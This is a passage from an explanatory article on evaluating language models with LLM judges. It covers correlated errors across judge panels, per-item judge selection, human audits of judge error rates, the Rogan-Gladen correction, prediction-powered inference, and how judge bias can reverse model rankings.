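A panel of k judges counts as k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes, where r is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes. Nine judges count as nine votes if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. On MNLI, the main dataset, r was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6.

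Kohli repeated the test on two more inference datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel beat the single judge by only 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within noise, and did worse on the other three datasets. If the panel members' mistakes had been independent, the panel should have reached about 94% on MNLI.

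Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. GPT-4o's mistakes on MNLI were more strongly correlated with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.588) than with those of OpenAI's own smaller model, GPT-4o-mini (0.437). Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped either. Across the four datasets, the best reliable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

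Agreement between judges was also weaker evidence of a correct label than it seems. All nine gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. This matters for the tiebreaker method, which accepts a verdict as soon as two judges agree on it.

However, a single judge isn't necessarily safer than a panel, because a researcher who picks one in advance may pick badly. Kohli could identify the best judge only by comparing all nine with people. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 64.6% of the MNLI items, the second-lowest of the nine and more than seven points below the panel.

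None of Kohli's tasks was question answering, and no judge had a reference answer. The samples also included many items that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. Judges that compare short answers with a reference may well overlap less, as Llama and Mistral did, but a panel of stronger models might not.

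### Do newer and stronger judges overlap less?

Stronger models seem to share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' wrong answers on existing benchmarks, one of which covered 349 models. Two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or if both were accurate. Accurate models may share more mistakes because they get the easy questions right and miss the same hard ones.

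*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. On a typical question, 87% of the models that were wrong had chosen the same wrong option. These models were answering rather than grading, but a judge that relies on its own beliefs could make the same mistakes when it grades.

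*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested how current models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, grade essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies against lists of criteria. It also tested Jev, a cheap classifier that gives a verdict and a confidence score but no explanation. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent of Jev's, the verdicts would have matched about half the time.

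Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated a scheme in which Jev grades everything and passes its least confident verdicts to a language model, much like the tiebreaker method. Even when they used the human labels to choose the best confidence threshold, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. They conclude that such schemes mainly save money.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. A weighted majority vote is the best way to combine verdicts if the judges' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. The paper describes such independence as implausible for language models, which often have similar designs and share training data or even a prompt template.

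Some researchers still prefer panels. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) uses a majority vote of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and argues that the three aren't redundant because the third vote often breaks a tie between the other two. Kappas for agreement among the judges ranged from 0.58 to 0.77. These indicate how often the third vote matters but don't measure how often it is right.

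### Choosing different judges for each answer

A fixed panel gives its weaker judges the same voting weight on every answer. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Jury-on-Demand, a method that chooses the judges separately for each item. The paper tests it on summaries and on answers that a model writes from retrieved documents. Judges scored each text for groundedness (whether the source supports it), relevance and completeness.

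For each of ten judges, Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. The predictions use features of the text, such as length, complexity and topic. For each new item, the system averages the scores of the judges with the highest predicted reliability, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

The table shows each method's correlation, measured by Kendall's tau, with human scores for the groundedness of answers written from documents. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical.

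| Method | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Plain average of all ten judges | 0.58 |
| Best single judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.63 |
| Fixed weights learned from human scores | 0.65 |
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 |

The plain average did worse than the best single judge, much as in Kohli's study. An average with learned, fixed weights did better than that judge, and choosing judges for each item added another 0.03. Jury-on-Demand also had the highest average correlation on the other five combinations of task and quality, though some leads were small. On one dataset of answers scored for completeness, it reached 0.44, compared with 0.43 for the best single judge.

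The method works because judges have different weaknesses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether summaries were grounded but one of the worst at judging whether they were complete. Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as other judges on short answers but much worse on long ones, where it often gave full marks to unsupported claims. The system learned to choose it less often for long answers.

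However, the system needs human scores for training. Li and colleagues used 60% of their labelled data to train it and another 20% to tune it, and its training carried over only partly to new subject areas. They didn't test it on right-or-wrong grading against a reference. Text features might help there too, since an answer's length can affect how well a judge grades it, but they would help less when the judge is wrong about a particular fact.

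## How can a single judge be checked and its scores corrected?

Someone who has only one judge can have people grade some of the same answers, measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, and use those rates to adjust the candidate's score. The human grades should cover answers from the same dataset and candidates being evaluated, because a judge's error rates vary with both.

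### Measuring the error rates

Suppose a judge grades 300 TriviaQA answers, 279 correct and 21 wrong. It rejects 20 of the correct answers and accepts 3 of the wrong ones. These hypothetical counts are one of the five combinations that fit GPT-4o's published score.

The judge rejected 20 of the 279 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 7.2% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 11%). It accepted 3 of the 21 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 14.3% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 35%). Narrowing the second interval to about plus or minus five points would take roughly 190 wrong answers. Since only 7% of the answers are wrong, people would have to label about 2,700 randomly drawn answers to find that many.

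Checking the judge takes less work if the sample includes a larger share of wrong answers. The judge's verdict helps to find them, since 18 of the 38 answers it rejected are wrong, compared with 3 of the 262 it accepted. Text matching helps to find those 3. It almost never accepts a wrong answer, so a wrong answer that the judge accepted will usually contain none of the references.

A check could go as follows:

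1. Fix the judge's prompt and snapshot, then have it grade every candidate's answers.
2. Group each candidate's answers by the judge's verdict and by whether they contain a reference. Draw at random from every group, but more heavily from those likely to hold wrong answers.
3. Have people label the drawn answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or the candidates' names.
4. Weight each label by the number of answers it stands for, and calculate both error rates for each candidate.
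5. Report the rates with their intervals and the number of labels in each class.

If people labelled all 38 rejected answers but only 62 of the accepted ones, leaving out the weights would give a false rejection rate of about 25% instead of 7%.

One human grader per answer may be enough if graders agree closely. Thakur and colleagues had three people label 1,200 answers, found near-perfect agreement, and used a single grader for the rest. The labels used to check the judge should be separate from those used to improve its prompt, or the judge would look better than it is. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that tools for building judges rarely keep the two sets apart.

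### What a small audit can show

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots answer worse on their websites than through the API. One of its tests was AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions with free-form answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and one of the researchers reviewed 100 grades and disagreed with 3.

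With 97% agreement on 100 answers, the interval for the disagreement rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%. The error rate within one class could be higher, but the researchers don't say whether the 3 errors were false acceptances or false rejections. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong and all 3 errors were false acceptances, the false acceptance rate would be 6%, with an interval from about 2% to 16%.

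The audit also can't show whether the grader treated all the systems alike. Seven systems, each tested in two ways, make 14 conditions, so an even split would give about seven reviewed answers per condition. The differences between website and developer access on this test ranged from 1.7 to 9.8 points across systems, and uneven grading could matter a lot for the smaller ones.

The reviewer saw the grader's output while checking it, which makes it easier to agree with a doubtful grade. On most of the other tests, the reviewer looked only at answers marked wrong or unreadable, so the review could find false rejections but not false acceptances.

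### Correcting the score

Once the error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the candidate's score:

True accuracy = (observed accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Observed accuracy is the share of answers the judge accepts. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

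The formula works because the judge accepts most of the correct answers and a few of the wrong ones:

Observed accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for true accuracy gives the correction. In the TriviaQA example:

- Observed accuracy = (259 + 3) / 300 = 0.873
- Sensitivity = 259 / 279 = 0.928
- Specificity = 18 / 21 = 0.857
- True accuracy = (0.873 + 0.857 − 1) / (0.928 + 0.857 − 1) = 0.930

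The judge's score is 87.3%, and the correction raises it to 93.0%, which matches the human figure. The match is exact only because people labelled all 300 answers, which makes the formula unnecessary here. The formula is useful when the judge has graded thousands of answers and people have labelled a few hundred.

A judge with fixed error rates can underrate one candidate and overrate another. With these rates, a candidate that is right 54% of the time would score 56.7%. False acceptances and false rejections cancel out at a true accuracy of about 67%, so candidates below that level score too high and those above it score too low.

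### How uncertain is the corrected score?

A corrected score is less precise than it looks, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate its variance as:

Variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q<sub>0</sub>(1 − q<sub>0</sub>)/m<sub>0</sub> + θ² × q<sub>1</sub>(1 − q<sub>1</sub>)/m<sub>1</sub>] / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)²

Here p is the observed accuracy on n answers, θ is the corrected accuracy, q<sub>1</sub> is sensitivity and q<sub>0</sub> is specificity. People have labelled m<sub>1</sub> correct and m<sub>0</sub> wrong answers. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (For small samples, Lee, Zeng and colleagues also add a success and a failure to each estimated error rate, which the figures below leave out.)

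The next table applies this to 300 new answers with the example's rates. The labelled answers are a separate sample, 93% of them correct.

| How the researcher treats the judge | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its raw verdicts | 87.3% | ±3.8 |
| Corrects, taking the error rates as exact | 93.0% | ±4.8 |
| Corrects, with rates from 300 labelled answers | 93.0% | ±6.1 |
| Corrects, with rates from 100 labelled answers | 93.0% | ±8.2 |

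The raw verdicts give the narrowest interval, but it ends at 91.1% and misses the true score.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from sensitivity, since 93% of the answers are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a rule of thumb for dividing labels between the classes, which here works out to about 17 wrong answers per 100 labels. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 9, barely more than the 7 in a random sample. Heavily oversampling wrong answers is therefore useful for measuring whether a judge catches them, but it does little to reduce the uncertainty of a corrected score as high as this one.

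### Borrowing error rates from another dataset

Reusing error rates that someone has already measured can mislead, as Badshah and Sajjad's results show. The table shows each judge's score for GPT-3.5's TriviaQA answers, corrected with that judge's error rates on GPT-3.5's HotpotQA answers. People accepted 93.0% of the TriviaQA answers.

| Judge | TriviaQA score from the judge | Corrected with HotpotQA rates |
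|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.0% | 102.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 88.7% |

One of the corrected scores is an impossible value, and the score for GPT-3.5 matches the human figure only by luck, because its error rates rose in both directions and the changes cancelled out. On average, the borrowed correction did not improve accuracy. The corrected scores are 3.9 points from the human figure and the uncorrected ones 3.8, though some of this is sampling error.

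The formula broke because the judge's two error rates changed, not because the base rate (the share of correct answers) did. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the formula still works when the base rate changes, provided both error rates stay the same.

Using error rates measured on another candidate can be worse. In the 2023 test on Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 as judge rejected 6% of FiD's correct answers and 35% of Bing Chat's, which were longer. About 80% of Bing Chat's answers were correct, but the judge accepted only about 54%. Correcting that score with FiD's error rates leaves it at 54%.

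### Combining a few human labels with many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine them. In the version called PPI++, the estimate is:

Estimate = human score on the labelled answers + λ × (judge's score on the other answers − judge's score on the labelled answers)

The weight λ, usually between 0 and 1, is set to make the estimate as precise as possible. In the TriviaQA example, λ is about 0.46. Suppose the judge accepts 87.3% of the labelled answers and 86.0% of 5,000 unlabelled answers. The unlabelled answers seem slightly worse, so the human score of 93.0% is adjusted to 93.0 + 0.46 × (86.0 − 87.3), or 92.4%. If the judge were useless, λ would be near 0 and the estimate would be close to the human score.

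The next table compares the margins of error from 300 human labels when the judge has graded a very large number of answers. The TriviaQA column uses the example's error rates, and the HotpotQA column uses a judge that is right 94.6% of the time on both classes. Both columns come from the standard large-sample formulas.

| Method | HotpotQA (54% correct) | TriviaQA (93% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.6 | ±2.9 |
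| Correction formula | ±2.9 | ±3.8 |
| PPI++ | ±2.6 | ±2.3 |

On HotpotQA, using the judge roughly halves the uncertainty in the score. On TriviaQA, the 300 human labels alone give a more precise score than the correction formula does, no matter how many answers the judge grades. PPI++ still helps a little there.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues looked for the same trade-off on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

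Arawjo's simulations suggest that PPI is worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and that a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The two judges in the table would have squared correlations of about 0.79 on HotpotQA and 0.36 on TriviaQA. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies these corrections automatically and does not run with fewer than 15 human labels.

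*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) includes a test on two question-answering systems, which each had to give an answer and a supporting document. The study combined 300 human labels with scores from an automatic grader, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to check whether one text supports another. It sorted the answers into five groups by grader score and estimated the grader's bias separately in each. This narrowed the confidence intervals by 22% for one system and 29% for the other, about as much as 200 to 300 more human labels would have.

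*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tries to identify the cases in which a judge can be trusted. It trains a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 will agree with people about which of two chatbot replies is better. Without the classifier to filter cases, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68.34% of the time.

PPI needs labels for each candidate's own answers, which the correction formula can sometimes do without. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the share of correct answers in the labelled set differs from the share in the set being scored. But the judge's error rates can vary so much between candidates that labelling some answers from each is safer with either method.

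### When do a judge's errors change a ranking?

If a judge has the same error rates for every candidate, its errors shrink the gaps between candidates but don't reorder them. Each gap is multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.785 in the TriviaQA example, so a true lead of 10 points would appear as 7.9. Close candidates become harder to separate, but the better candidate still scores higher with enough answers.

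If the judge's error rates differ between candidates, it can reverse their ranking or make equally accurate candidates look different. Suppose two candidates are each right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 10% of the wrong answers from both. It rejects 3% of the first candidate's correct answers and 8% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. The judge would score them at 79.6% and 75.6%. With 5,000 answers from each, the margin of error on that four-point gap is only 1.6 points, so the gap would be statistically significant even though the candidates are equally accurate.

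The judge in this example agrees well with people, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.76. Arawjo warns that such figures don't justify running statistical tests on raw judge scores. In simulations with numerical ratings, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement between judge and people was "almost perfect" by many common measures. For right-or-wrong verdicts and Cohen's kappa, the risk was smaller but didn't disappear. Scoring more answers doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not the judge's bias.

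*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversed ranking in real data. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
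| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma did better than Qwen in biology, but the judge's raw verdicts put it well behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates more than doubled the error, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which magnifies any mismatch between the shared rates and each model's own. That divisor was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, on which the judge was barely better than guessing. PPI++ ranked the two models correctly but overstated Gemma's lead. The biology result is an extreme case, since a judge that compares short answers with a reference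 is usually far more accurate.

The math result suggests that a shared correction can mislead in ordinary use. The judge's quality didn't differ clearly between the two models, yet the correction gave Qwen a confident lead when the two were practically tied. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model and the difference in judge quality between them, and making a weaker claim when those figures look bad.

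Scoring errors that affect some systems more than others are an old problem in question answering. In *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021), people reviewed answers that text matching had rejected and judged 30% of them correct. Counting only the definitely correct ones raised scores by 18% to 32% of their original values, depending on the system.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a more systematic bias in judges that have no reference and mark other models against their own answers. Such a judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it accepts mistakes it shares with them, and underrates stronger models, because it can't reward a correct answer to a question it got wrong. Both weaker and stronger models therefore appear closer to the judge's level than they are. Some judges also greatly inflated the scores of models from the same company.

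A direct way to check a judge is to correct its errors by hand and see whether the ranking changes. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, did this for 50 images from five models. The leading model stayed first, and the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.80, which means that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. This result is encouraging about the leader, but with about ten images per model, if they were evenly divided, it is weak evidence about the order of closely matched models. *KnowVis* warns that the errors may matter more elsewhere in the benchmark.

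### Tests for replacing human graders

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a model can replace human graders. It requires at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. The model gets an allowance for being cheaper, from 0.1 against crowd workers to 0.2 against experts. It passes if it beats at least half of the people after the allowance.

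GPT-4o passed on six of ten datasets with a plain prompt. For example, it passed on yes-or-no questions about climate articles but failed on rating summaries and comparing chatbot conversations. None of the ten datasets involved grading factual answers.

The test could be too easy on a set like TriviaQA. With an allowance of 0.15, the value used for skilled annotators, the judge in the TriviaQA example would pass despite scoring the candidate almost six points too low. A program that accepted every answer would also pass, since it would differ from the students on only about 7% of them. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced classes, which would be the right one here.

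*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and measures agreement within the group, corrected for chance. By default, the model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%, allowing for sampling error. About 100 items were often enough, although tasks with only two possible labels need more.

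Models passed the test in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 95 if each model used its best prompt. One image dataset also had independent correct labels, which allowed a check on the test. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. None of the datasets tested the grading of factual answers.

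This test would give the opposite result on the TriviaQA example. The three students' chance-corrected agreement was about 0.95, and replacing one of them with the judge would lower it to less than 0.7. The default margin allows a drop of only about 0.005. When people agree that closely, almost any judge will fail, including some that would be accurate enough after a correction. Replacement tests measure whether a model is as good as one more human grader, not whether its total score is right.

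None of these methods can detect a mistake that both the judge and the people checking it make, such as relying on an outdated reference.
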